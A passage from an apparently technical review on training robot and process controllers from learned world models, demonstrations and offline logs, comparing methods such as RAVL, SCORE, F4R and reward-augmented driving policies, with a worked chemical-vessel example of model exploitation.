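The average success rate rose from 56% to 82%, while training time fell by just over a fifth. Training time fell most for insertion, by half, and least for pick and place, by 9%. The 59% reduction that the paper highlights is in training updates, which use computing time but cause no wear. Two other methods that relied more on predicted experience reached average success rates of 64% and 69% with the same video model.

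Other teams skip practice on the robot and train the policy entirely on the model's predictions. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, did this for three real robots. With 4 hours of recordings, an arm learned to push a T-shaped block; with 12 hours, a four-legged robot learned to push a cube into a goal; and with 20.9 hours, a humanoid learned to lift a box by its handle. Most of the recordings were unstructured play, which needs few resets and can be reused for other tasks. *WorldPlanner* (2025) likewise reports using about four hours of play for one arm, then training the model for three days on a single graphics card. Computing can take longer than collecting data on the robot. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), the model needed only 100 recorded runs of a task, but training the policy inside it took 25 to 35 hours.

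### Small errors and false recoveries

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model to obtain the next one, so errors accumulate. Suppose a model of the vessel has the right equation, x(next) = 1.2x + u, except that every prediction is too low by 0.01. The 20% growth also applies to the earlier errors, so after n steps the prediction is too low by

0.01 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

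If a model adds an error of 0.01 at each step and existing deviation grows by 20% per step, the prediction is off by 0.07 after 5 steps, 0.26 after 10 and 1.87 after 20. If the deviation shrank by 20% per step instead, the total would never exceed 0.05. How many steps ahead an engineer can trust a model therefore depends on the machine as well as on the model's accuracy.

Planning afresh at every step removes the accumulated error, since each plan starts from a new measurement. It does not correct the model. Suppose the vessel's log contains only small commands, and the network predicts those correctly but credits large commands with 1.5 times their true effect. It then predicts that full cooling lowers the deviation by 0.75, not 0.5. Cooling can offset the 20% growth as long as

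0.2x ≤ 0.75, or x ≤ 3.75

while the true limit is 2.5. If the reaction runs faster at higher temperatures and the reward counts output, the planner has a reason to let the deviation rise to 3. According to the model, full cooling would then bring it down to 2.85, 2.67 and 2.45, and the vessel could be back at its set point in nine steps. In reality, full cooling cannot save the vessel from there, and the deviation passes 5 at that same ninth step.

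The first new measurement, 3.10, differs from the model's prediction by 0.25, but by then the system can no longer recover. A planner that keeps using the same model still classifies the state as recoverable until the deviation reaches 3.99.

This is model exploitation. The opposite error would have been less dangerous. If the model predicted only 0.8 times the true effect of full cooling, it would put the limit at 2, and the planner would give up some output. A planner that maximises predicted return avoids states that the model wrongly rates as bad and moves towards those it wrongly rates as good. Searching for the highest estimate biases a critic in the same way.

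### When a model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

return of A > return of B in the model, but return of A < return of B in reality

For the vessel, A lets the deviation rise to 3 and B keeps it at 2. The model ranks A higher because of A's output, but in reality A destroys the equipment.

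The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in the order of their real returns or gives them all the same return. The proof compares the directions in which a small change to a policy raises its return in the model and in reality. If these directions differ for any policy, some small change improves that policy in the model and makes it worse in reality. If they always match, the two rankings must be identical. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem.

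The result is weaker than the title suggests. A model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking already almost fits the definition, and the theorem adds only that the differences cannot all be ties. It does not show that a planner will find the reversed pair or that the reversal will matter. Limiting the set of policies can also help. In one of the paper's examples, a model that mixes the true probabilities with 30% pure chance still ranks every policy correctly, as long as the policies differ in a single number.

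A second theorem deals with the size of the reversal. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on wrong next states, in any state and for any action. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each if

1 / (1 − γ) ≤ ½ × [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

The left side is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, which is also the highest possible return. To rule out reversals of more than 1% of that return, δ must be at most about 1 in 10,000. With γ = 0.9, δ can be as large as about 1 in 900 for the same relative margin.

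The example behind this formula shows that a small model error can roughly halve the reward. A plant earns a reward of 1 per step and has two commands, one safe and one with a 1% chance of shutting the plant down for good. If the model swaps the two, δ is only 0.01, but the policy that scores best in the model earns about 50 on average, while the other earns 100.

The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, but the vessel's temperature is continuous. The vessel and the model each produce one exact next temperature, so any model error, even 0.001, puts all the probability on a wrong state. Then δ = 1, and the formula guarantees a horizon of only 1 + ε steps. Dividing temperatures into intervals would make the theory apply, but δ would then depend on the width of the intervals. An engineer also cannot read δ from a log, because it covers every state and action, including those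 that nobody has tried. The formula explains why long plans need very accurate models, but it is hard to use as a test for a particular machine.

### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether model errors are the only problem by giving a perfect model to MOBILE, a leading offline method that normally learns its model from the log. Using logs from three simulated robots, they replaced the learned model with the simulator that had produced the logs. The scores below are averages over three logs for each robot, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. RAVL is the remedy they propose.

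| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 88 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 108 | 32 | 103 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 98 | 8 | 97 |

The cause is that these methods predict only a few steps from a recorded state, to limit the growth of errors. Some states can then appear only at the end of a prediction. The critic uses its value estimate for such a state in the target for the previous state, but nothing corrects that estimate because the program never simulates what follows. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek that state, and the Bellman updates spread the error to earlier states.

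The same effect occurs in the vessel even when the program uses the true equation. Suppose all recorded deviations lie within 1, and the program predicts three steps at a time. With full heating, the deviation can reach 1.70 after one step, 2.54 after two and 3.55 after three. Deviations between 2.54 and 3.55 therefore occur only at the end of a prediction. They all lead to damage, but every prediction stops before the damage occurs.

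Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a simple two-dimensional task, where correcting the critic at the end-point states, 0.4% of all states, was enough to make learning succeed. On the walking robot, they also checked whether false rewards from the model could explain the critic's runaway estimates. The rewards would have had to be around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

The problem had gone unnoticed because most offline methods subtract a penalty where the networks of an ensemble disagree. The networks disagree more the farther a state is from the data, and the end-point states also tend to be far from it, so the penalty happened to keep the policy away from them. With the true dynamics there is no disagreement, so the penalty falls to zero. RAVL instead trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate in each target. With learned models, it did about as well as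 the best earlier methods.

The result matters for ordinary projects, even though nobody has a perfect model of a real plant. If a better model shrinks the penalty, the controller trained with it may be worse, so engineers need to repeat their tests after improving the model. RAVL does not address large prediction errors. The models in these benchmarks were already very accurate, and Sims and colleagues suggest combining RAVL with a penalty when the model is less accurate.

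### Grasps that succeeded only in the model

Contact between objects is among the hardest things to predict. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists it as an open problem, along with *hallucination*, the prediction of events that could not happen. Sommer and Schilling (2026) found both problems together in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. Their planner is a network that revises a plan of 25 actions several times, using the predicted result and a critic's score for that result. It learns which revisions help by training on a fixed world model. In one test, a simulated arm has to move a cube to a goal position using only camera images as input.

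The planner did far better than conventional ones, but when Sommer and Schilling inspected the remaining failures, they found errors in the model. In some plans the gripper missed the cube, and the model still predicted that the cube would attach itself to the arm. Limiting the planner's actions to a range close to the demonstrated ones had not prevented these false grasps. A better search would not have helped either, because the model predicted that these plans would succeed.

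They let the trained planner run, added its failures to the data, and retrained first the model and then the planner. In many episodes the cube counts as delivered even if the arm does nothing, which gives a success rate of 56% without any effort. The adjusted score removes this share:

adjusted score = (success rate − 56) / (100 − 56) × 100

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
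|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

False grasps became much rarer with LeWM but did not disappear. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds and kept the better one for each model, the first for LeWM and the second for PLDM. They do not know under what conditions the exploitation returns. All the experiments were in simulation, where a failed grasp does no damage.

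Spieler and Behnke looked for the same problem and found little of it. They ran three trained policies ten times each on a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright, and the predicted returns were close to the actual ones. They suggest this was because the predictions were short and replanning at every step made up for some errors.

The two findings are compatible. Dream-MPC starts from a policy's proposals and changes them only a little, so it rarely needs the model to predict the results of unusual actions. In this test it also kept collecting new experience during training, which corrects the model in the states that the policy visits, whereas Sommer and Schilling's planner trained on a model that stayed fixed. The tasks also differ, since a pendulum makes no contact with other objects, while a grasp depends on a few millimetres. Spieler and Behnke report the comparison on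 only this task, so it shows that exploitation is avoidable in some conditions, not that it is rare. Comparing predicted and actual returns takes little effort, and an engineer can do it with any model-based controller. A predicted return that is regularly higher than the actual one is a sign of exploitation.

### Penalties for disagreement

The most common remedy uses the ensemble. If its networks predict different next states, the data do not determine the answer, and the program lowers the reward:

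reward = r − λ × disagreement

Suppose five models of the vessel estimate the effect of full cooling at 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 times its true value. From x = 3, their predictions range from 2.85 to 3.15, and the penalty for this spread makes the state less attractive to the planner. A more cautious planner could require that every model predicts a recovery. The 0.9 model would then set the limit at 2.25, just inside the true one. But if all five networks extrapolate in the same way and arrive at 1.5, their predictions are identical, so the penalty is zero where it is needed.

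Disagreement among critics can warn of poor performance, but penalizing it can make a controller worse. In Spieler and Behnke's tests with a simulated running dog, runs in which several critics disagreed had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. But when they added a penalty for this disagreement to the planner of TD-MPC2, a widely used model-based method, its scores fell in all three groups of tasks. With another method, the penalty helped slightly in two of the three groups. A penalty also steers the controller away from good actions that are unfamiliar.

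Shorter predictions limit the growth of errors, but they miss failures that develop slowly. A three-step plan for the vessel does not cover damage that occurs at the ninth step, so the critic has to account for it. Sims and colleagues showed how the critic can go wrong.

### Detectors of false predictions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to recognise bad predictions. They replay recorded actions in a video model and compare the result with the real recording in four respects, including depth and the movement of objects. From these comparisons the detector learns to give each piece of predicted video, eight images long, a score H between 0 (reliable) and 1 (false). During policy training, the program then uses

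reward = (1 − α × H) × original reward

On three groups of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. The best competing method, which also practises in a world model but has no such detector, reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from practising in a world model. On two tasks with a real humanoid, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 27 before training and 29 for the competing method. These differences could easily be due to chance.

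With α = 0.3, the best setting for two of the three groups, a policy can still gain from exploiting the model, because a predicted success that the detector rates as completely false receives 70% of the reward, while a correctly predicted failure receives none. Raising α to 1 removes that gain but also reduces the reward for real successes whose images are merely blurred. That setting worked best for the third group, where false predictions built up more. The reported results are not fully consistent. Chen and colleagues state that they chose α separately for each group, but their main comparison gives 61.6% for the third group, although they report 66.2% for it with α = 1.

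### Repairing the model

People can often see at once that a prediction is impossible. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use this to correct a model without new data from the machine. A person sees two predicted sequences, a and b, and chooses the more realistic one. Let L be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step of a sequence. Training adjusts the model so that

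probability of choosing a = 1 / (1 + exp(L(b) − L(a)))

matches the choices. The wording of the question matters. Asked which sequence does the task better, a person may choose the one that reaches the goal quickly by passing through a wall, which would reinforce the error.

RENEW asks mostly about states where an ensemble's predictions differ. On simulated 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were about randomly chosen states. In a puzzle game, RENEW improved the model, while random questions made it worse. However, each answer contains little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, even though the answers came from a program with access to the true dynamics. The method also depends on errors that people can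 see. People would easily notice a cube jumping into a gripper, but they would not notice from two temperature curves that one assumes 1.5 times too much cooling.

New recordings from the machine do not have this limit. In the WorldSample experiments, adding the robot's own attempts to the video model's training data improved the predicted images by 19.4 decibels over training on demonstrations alone, making the squared error about 87 times smaller. Xue, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the attempts, which include failures and recoveries that no demonstrator would show. *World-Gymnast* (2026) also reports better results on a real robot after improving the model and the policy in turn.

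Amigo and colleagues deliberately look for errors in the learned model. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset acts inside the model and notes where it behaves oddly. The team also uses reinforcement learning to find policies that earn suspiciously high returns in the model, runs those policies on the real robot, and retrains the model on what happens. For the humanoid, seven rounds produced 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of recordings.

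This means carrying out actions that the engineers already suspect of being wrong. The humanoid's joint targets could move by at most 0.02 radians per step, or 0.2 radians per second, so it could not make sudden large movements. In the vessel, running the policy that exploits the model's error would destroy the equipment. But the same error also appears at a deviation of 1, where the model predicts that one step of full cooling leads to 0.45 and the real vessel goes to 0.70, so a single harmless test of a large command would reveal it. If the model were wrong only at deviations above 2.5, perhaps because the contents begin to boil there, no safe test could reveal the error, and the engineer would have to keep the controller out of that region by other means.

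## The methods compared on the same tasks

An engineer with a recorded log can use it to imitate the recorded behavior, train a critic or fit a model of the system. Results from separate papers rarely show which method is best, because the machines, data and scoring differ. But some studies have run several methods on the same data.

### Critics, models and hybrids on a noisy plant

In *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022) tested nine offline methods on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator modelled on industrial control problems. Its transitions are noisy, and the controller receives only part of the state. Most robot simulators used for such tests have no noise.

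Three controllers generated the 16 datasets. The first was close to optimal, the second was mediocre and steered three settings to a fixed, fairly harmless point, and the third was bad and steered them to a point with very low rewards. Depending on the dataset, random actions replaced between 0% and 100% of the controller's actions. The datasets without random actions are the most similar to a plant's routine logs.

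Five of the methods train only a critic. MOOSE and WSBC have no critic and instead run the policy through a learned model for a limited number of steps, adjusting the policy directly to raise the predicted return. MOOSE penalises actions unlike the logged ones, and WSBC keeps the policy's network weights close to those of a clone. The last two, MOPO and MOReL, are hybrids that use a model to generate extra transitions and then train a critic on them.

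Without trials on the plant, an engineer cannot tell when to stop training. Swazinna and colleagues therefore took the results from the last tenth of training in five runs and reported the tenth percentile, a level that about nine in ten stopping points would exceed. These are the scores for the logs without random actions, where values closer to zero are better:

| Method | Type | Bad controller | Mediocre controller | Near-optimal controller |
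|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSBC | model | −134 | −71 | −60 |
| MOOSE | model | −311 | −83 | −60 |
| TD3+BC | critic | −326 | −80 | −60 |
| CQL | critic | −292 | −89 | −61 |
| BCQ | critic | −313 | −105 | −60 |
| BEAR | critic | −322 | −111 | −61 |
| BRAC | critic | −274 | −117 | −127 |
| MOPO | hybrid | −124 | −102 | −126 |
| MOReL | hybrid | −144 | −122 | −284 |

WSBC or MOOSE came first on 13 of the 16 datasets. The hybrids did well on the bad controller's log, where almost any departure from the recorded behaviour was an improvement, but poorly on most others. MOReL is meant to stop a prediction when its models disagree, but it often continued for hundreds of steps. On every dataset with random actions, its policies drove the system to an outer edge of its settings, usually one with no data. The hybrids also had trouble distinguishing noisy regions of the plant from regions with too little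 data, because predictions are uncertain in both.

Swazinna and colleagues developed both MOOSE and WSBC, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. WSBC also had one severe failure that an engineer would not have expected from the neighbouring results. On the mediocre controller's log, it scored −243 with 60% random actions, compared with −69 at 40% and −63 at 80%.

Both hybrids date from 2020. Sims and colleagues have since identified one reason such methods fail, which is that the critic's estimates at the end of short predictions go uncorrected. They also proposed a remedy, so the ranking of these particular methods may be out of date, but industrial logs are still noisy and narrow.

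### When rewards improve on copying

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches in theory and in simulation. They consider tasks with a total reward of at most 1, such as a grasp that either succeeds or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the return that each method loses compared with the best policy is at most

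cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

S is the number of states, H is the effective horizon and N is the number of recorded steps. C compares how often actions appear in the data with how often they appear under the best policy. It is 1 if the data come from that policy, and 1.01 if one of its actions appears about 1% less often than it would under the policy.

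If S = 100, H = 100 and there are a million recorded steps, then SH/N = 0.01. With C = 1, the upper limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. With C = 1.01, the limit for cloning rises to 0.51, while the limit for offline reinforcement learning stays at about 0.11. More data of the same kind would lower the limit for offline reinforcement learning, but it would not reduce the 0.5 that the mismatch adds to the limit for cloning. Because these are upper limits, cloning may do badly in the second case but won't necessarily.

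A clone and CQL learned from the same expert data on 11 simulated tasks. With its standard settings, CQL did better than the clone on only one task. Kumar and colleagues then tuned CQL without new trials, for instance by simplifying the critic's network when its estimates became extremely negative. The tuned version did better than the clone on eight tasks, though sometimes by less than the spread between training runs.

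The largest gains came from imperfect data. On three manipulation tasks, Kumar and colleagues replaced the expert recordings with the same amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

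The critic can learn which actions to avoid from failed attempts with low rewards, but not from expert recordings. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) still recommend plain cloning as a simple and good choice for expert demonstrations, and note that in the worst case no method can do better with such data (*Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*). Offline reinforcement learning can do better when most states allow many good actions and only a few demand precision. For example, a robot can steer almost anywhere in a wide corridor but must aim carefully at a narrow doorway.

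A more recent test supports the same division. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compares cloning with IQL on data pooled from different robots. On expert data for forward walking, the two methods scored almost the same, 63.3 and 63.4. On a dataset with many poor runs, IQL scored 54.6 and cloning 49.7. According to the paper, few large pre-trained robot policies have used offline reinforcement learning so far, partly because much robot data has no rewards. Two other robot studies from 2026 instead clone real demonstrations first and then improve the clone by trial and error in simulation.

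### An hour of corrections or a rebuilt scene

When a cloned policy fails on a real robot, the engineer can record more demonstrations or recreate the failure in a simulator. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on four robot-arm tasks: picking fruit, placing a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls and putting a block in a drawer. The starting policy was a version of π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the chess experiment.

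One copy of the policy learned from an hour of real demonstrations, recorded in the conditions where the original had failed. F4R used the same hour to prepare a simulation, spending 50 minutes on reconstruction and 10 minutes on simulated runs in 256 parallel copies:

1. A vision-language model watches videos of failed attempts and identifies the cause, such as a drawer that faces an unusual direction.
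2. The program builds a simulated scene from a phone video of the workspace and the robot's own images of the objects. It then varies the conditions that seem to have caused the failure.
3. It adapts successful real runs to these new scenes, keeps those that succeed in simulation, and trains the policy on them together with the original demonstrations.
4. The PPO algorithm trains the policy further by trial and error in the same scenes.

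Each policy then made 80 real attempts under the original conditions and 80 under the failure conditions. RLinf-Co is a similar method that randomises the simulation broadly instead of around the observed failures.

| Policy | Success, original conditions | Success, failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original clone | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| One hour of corrective demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| RLinf-Co | 87.5% | 77.5% |
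| F4R without reinforcement learning | 90% | 83.75% |
| F4R without simulated demonstrations | 76.25% | 32.5% |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90% |

Under the original conditions, F4R and the hour of demonstrations did about equally well. Under the failure conditions, F4R succeeded 15 more times out of 80, which is unlikely to be chance. But reinforcement learning explains little of that difference. The simulated demonstrations alone raised success from 26.25% to 83.75%. Reinforcement learning then added five successes, which could be chance. Without those demonstrations, the policy rarely succeeded in the difficult scenes, so it had few rewards to learn from.

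The comparison is therefore mostly between real demonstrations and a much larger number of simulated ones. The two sides had equal time to prepare data, but not equal numbers of runs or computing power. The result also depends on a correct diagnosis. In a separate test, the first diagnosis was right for 69 of 80 labelled attempts. Most of the cases still wrong after a second try involved a slightly shifted camera.

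### Reinforcement learning within the clone's own actions

Trial and error in a rebuilt scene can also teach a policy to exploit flaws in the simulator. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* by allowing only actions that a policy cloned from real demonstrations could already produce. These actions are the cloned policy's *support*.

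Their method, SCORE, relies on a clone that turns random numbers z and the robot's observation o into an action, much as a diffusion policy does:

action = clone(o, z)

The clone stays fixed. In simulation, a second policy learns to choose z instead of sampling it at random, mainly from a reward for completing the task. The full method also adds a small correction to the action, which improves precision but slightly loosens the restriction. A stricter version, SCORE-DSRL, omits the correction.

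A more common approach is to penalise the new policy for differing from the clone, much as TD3+BC penalises differences from the logged actions. Suppose the clone takes a slow route in nine runs out of ten and a fast one in the tenth. Such a penalty discourages the new policy from always taking the fast route, whereas SCORE can choose that route every time because the clone already produces it.

Yu, Huey and colleagues tested six policies on eight tasks with a multi-fingered robot hand, such as pouring a ball from one cup into another and picking up a credit card. They had recorded between 90 and 170 demonstrations per task. The averages were:

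| Policy | Restriction | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | no reinforcement learning | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| FPO | none | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| RialTo | penalty for differing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Residual-RL | small correction to the clone's action | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| SCORE-DSRL | only the clone's actions | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | the clone's actions plus a small correction | 76.2% | 89.9% |

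The simulated tests covered a wider range of starting positions and physical conditions, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Even so, FPO did far better in simulation, but its real success rate was less than half the clone's. When the task was to push a ball into a goal, FPO learned to hit the table hard with the hand and trap the ball, using contact effects that exist only in the simulator. It succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts and 20% of real ones.

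RialTo's results depended on the weight of its penalty. In the cube-picking task, a low weight led to a dangerous strategy, and a very high one preserved the clone's faults. The best setting reached 60% on the robot, compared with 100% for SCORE.

The restriction also limits what SCORE can learn. For the cube task, Yu, Huey and colleagues added 40 demonstrations to an existing 70. SCORE reached 40% when the added demonstrations were ordinary successful grasps and 100% when they showed deliberate misses and drops followed by a recovery, although the clone itself did no better. SCORE could learn to pinch a carrot when its clone had learned to grasp bottles, but a clone trained on cups never produced a suitable pinch. By the same logic, SCORE can still choose a dangerous action if the clone can produce it.

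These averages cover tasks with only 8 to 24 real attempts each, so the differences between the two versions of SCORE on single tasks could be due to chance. But the overall gap between SCORE and unrestricted training is too large to be explained by chance.

### Adding rewards to cloned driving

Driving companies have far more demonstrations than robot laboratories. Using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, researchers at Waymo and Google, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, compared cloning, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two. The mixture maximises

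return + λ × log-probability of the recorded actions

The reward contains only safety terms, which penalise the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. The car learns other behaviour, such as driving at a normal speed, through imitation. Lu and colleagues also tested MGAIL, which imitates whole simulated drives instead of single actions.

Every policy was trained on the hardest tenth of the recordings. A test drive lasted ten seconds and counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Progress is the distance the car covered compared with the human driver's.

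| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of drives | Failures, all drives | Progress, all drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Mixture | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest drives, the mixture had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the best imitation method, but over all drives it had slightly more. It also covered less distance, so part of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made up much of the difference in distance without a large rise in failures.

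The other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures each for the mixture and MGAIL. In 15 of the mixture's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked, so the test probably overstates the mixture's failures.

Later work confirms that rewards can help and that a badly chosen one can make a clone more dangerous. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a published driving planner to a new vehicle, using recordings from 13.2 km of city driving. They tested the adapted planner in 90 four-second events in generated video, half of them chosen because the original planner had failed there.

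| Training | Score for single plans | Success | Collisions | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| Cloning on the new recordings | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Cloning, then reward for the whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Cloning, then reward for the executed drive | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The planner predicts several seconds of driving, but the car follows only the first half-second before it plans again. After cloning, the first part of each plan was on average 0.64 m/s faster than the car's current speed. This excess barely affects the reward for the whole plan, and training on that reward raised the excess to 0.70 m/s. If nothing counteracted it, seven new plans in a four-second event would add almost 5 m/s to the car's speed.

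The better reward scores the drive that results from repeatedly carrying out these first parts, and it also favours the speed changes typical of human drivers. It cut the excess speed to −0.07 m/s. The rise in collisions from 7.8% to 12.2% was measured on only 90 events, so it could be chance, but the speed measurements support the explanation. In the same experiment on a public benchmark, however, the whole-plan reward lowered collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%.

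Two other studies improved a driving policy after supervised training. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the share of simulated drives that left the road from 24% to 12%. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses recordings of human drivers taking over from the system. Imitating these takeovers raised success in difficult scenarios from 70.9% to 75.3%, and a more elaborate method reached 81.6%. In one test, the original policy braked at 2.5 m/s² for a pedestrian and hit them, while the improved policy braked earlier and harder, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

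### What a success rate leaves out

A policy can succeed more often and still cause more harm. When Zhu and colleagues cloned the new recordings, success rose from 82.2% to 84.4%, but collisions also rose. The clone no longer stalled, and stalls and collisions both count as failures. In the ball-pushing task, FPO succeeded in 20% of real attempts and the clone in 13%, so ranking by success would put FPO first even though it is the policy that strikes the table. Engineers comparing methods therefore need separate counts of collisions, excessive force and time outside the limits.

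Results are also hard to compare across studies because the studies use different amounts of data, and the ranking of methods may change with the amount. Even the hardest tenth of Waymo's recordings contains roughly 1,000 times as much driving as Zhu and colleagues had, and SCORE started with about 100 demonstrations per task.

Most of the successful systems also combine several sources of learning, so their success cannot be credited to reinforcement learning or imitation as a whole. SCORE uses demonstrations and a simulator, and F4R adds a language model's diagnosis. Tests that remove one part at a time, as F4R's did, are more useful for choosing a method than comparisons between two complete systems.

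### What each source needs and how it fails

The table covers each source used on its own. "New trials" means runs on the real machine during training, not the tests that any controller needs before use.

| Source | What it needs | New trials | Usual unsafe behaviour | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge and simulators | Equations, a list of hazards and a reward | None, apart from short runs to measure the machine | Exploits a simulator error or meets a hazard that nobody listed | Performance drops in a second simulator | Fit the simulator to measurements and add missing hazards |
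| Demonstrations | An expert, and tens to thousands of recordings | No trial and error, but the expert must operate the machine | Drifts away from the expert's states and cannot recover | Errors grow during long test runs despite a low validation loss | Record recoveries, or add noise while the expert demonstrates |
| Operating logs | States, varied actions and their results, including some violations | None | Chooses a rare action that the critic overrates | The critic's estimates exceed the highest possible return | Stay near logged actions and make small planned changes to fill gaps |
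| Learned model | Recorded transitions with varied actions | None offline, otherwise minutes to hours of practice | Seeks states where the model is too optimistic | Predicted returns regularly exceed actual ones | Shorten predictions, penalise disagreement and retrain on new data |

According to Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model has no safety guarantees of its own. With a learned model, engineers can add a safety filter or other tools from control theory. A policy cloned from an optimisation program can stay within that program's limits if the engineer leaves a margin larger than the policy's error.

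### A plant with ten years of routine logs

A log with one entry every five minutes reaches about a million entries in ten years, but recording more of the same operation adds little if the actions hardly vary.

The engineer can check how much the recorded setpoints vary under the same measurements by training a network to predict each setpoint from the measurements available at the time. If the predictions are almost perfect, the log contains few alternative actions for a critic to compare. Otherwise, the operators may have used information that was not logged, as they did with the vessel's delivery notes.

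For a plant whose logs show little variation, the best first step is to build a simulator from domain knowledge. The engineer writes the known equations, fits their constants to recent logs and uses the simulator to look for savings. Small planned setpoint changes, well inside the recoverable set, can then test the most promising savings and add variety to the log. Swazinna and colleagues' results suggest that this variety helps. On the mediocre controller's log, replacing 20% of the actions with random ones improved BCQ's score from −105 to −77 and MOOSE's from −83 to −77. A real plant could not accept so many random actions, so its gains would probably be smaller.

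Offline reinforcement learning is the better choice when several operators or controllers have run the plant in different ways. Kumar and colleagues give the example of heating and cooling logs from several buildings, each controlled imperfectly in its own way. A critic could combine the best decisions from these logs. In such cases, the engineer should start with a simple method that stays near the logged actions, such as TD3+BC, and compare it with a model-based one such as WSBC.

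If a plant already runs close to its optimum, it may be best to keep the existing controller, because a new one can improve performance only slightly and could make it much worse. On the near-optimal log without random actions, six of the nine methods scored within about one point of each other, while the other three did far worse.

### A robot arm with fifty demonstrations

Fifty successful demonstrations are too few to train a policy from scratch for most precise tasks, and they contain no failures for a critic to learn from. The engineer should therefore start with a policy already trained on other robots and train it further to imitate the fifty demonstrations. Even such a policy may need practice in simulation first, as it did in Kripner and Straka's chess experiment.

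Next, the engineer runs real attempts at low speed and force, from varied starting positions, and notes how each one fails. *SAFER* (2026) points out that demonstrations without mistakes also contain no corrections, so the engineer can use the failures to record some recoveries, such as missing the object and grasping it again. SCORE's cube experiment suggests that these recoveries are more useful than further perfect grasps if reinforcement learning is to follow, even when the cloned policy does not improve at first.

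The next step depends on the object. For rigid objects that are easy to scan, such as cups and blocks, F4R's results favour rebuilding the scenes where the policy fails and generating simulated demonstrations there. If the policy is still slow or imprecise, reinforcement learning restricted to the clone's actions can follow. For cloth, cables or liquids, simulated contact is less reliable, so another hour of corrective demonstrations is the safer choice. In F4R's tests, that hour alone raised success under the failure conditions from 26% to 71%.

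The rebuilt scene can also help engineers choose between candidate policies before running them on the arm. Yu, Wang and colleagues compared simulated and real success for 24 policies, trained on 10, 30 or 50 demonstrations for each of eight tasks, and found a correlation of 0.76. That is enough to discard the weakest candidates, but not to predict how often the chosen one will succeed. Engineers should also watch the simulated runs, because a policy can score excellently even if it strikes the table.

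## Blocking unsafe actions while the controller runs

None of the training methods rules out dangerous actions, so engineers can add a safety filter that checks every action while the policy runs. Schoellig and colleagues point out that filters work independently of the policy, so the same filter can check actions from a policy trained by imitation, a planner or a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning.

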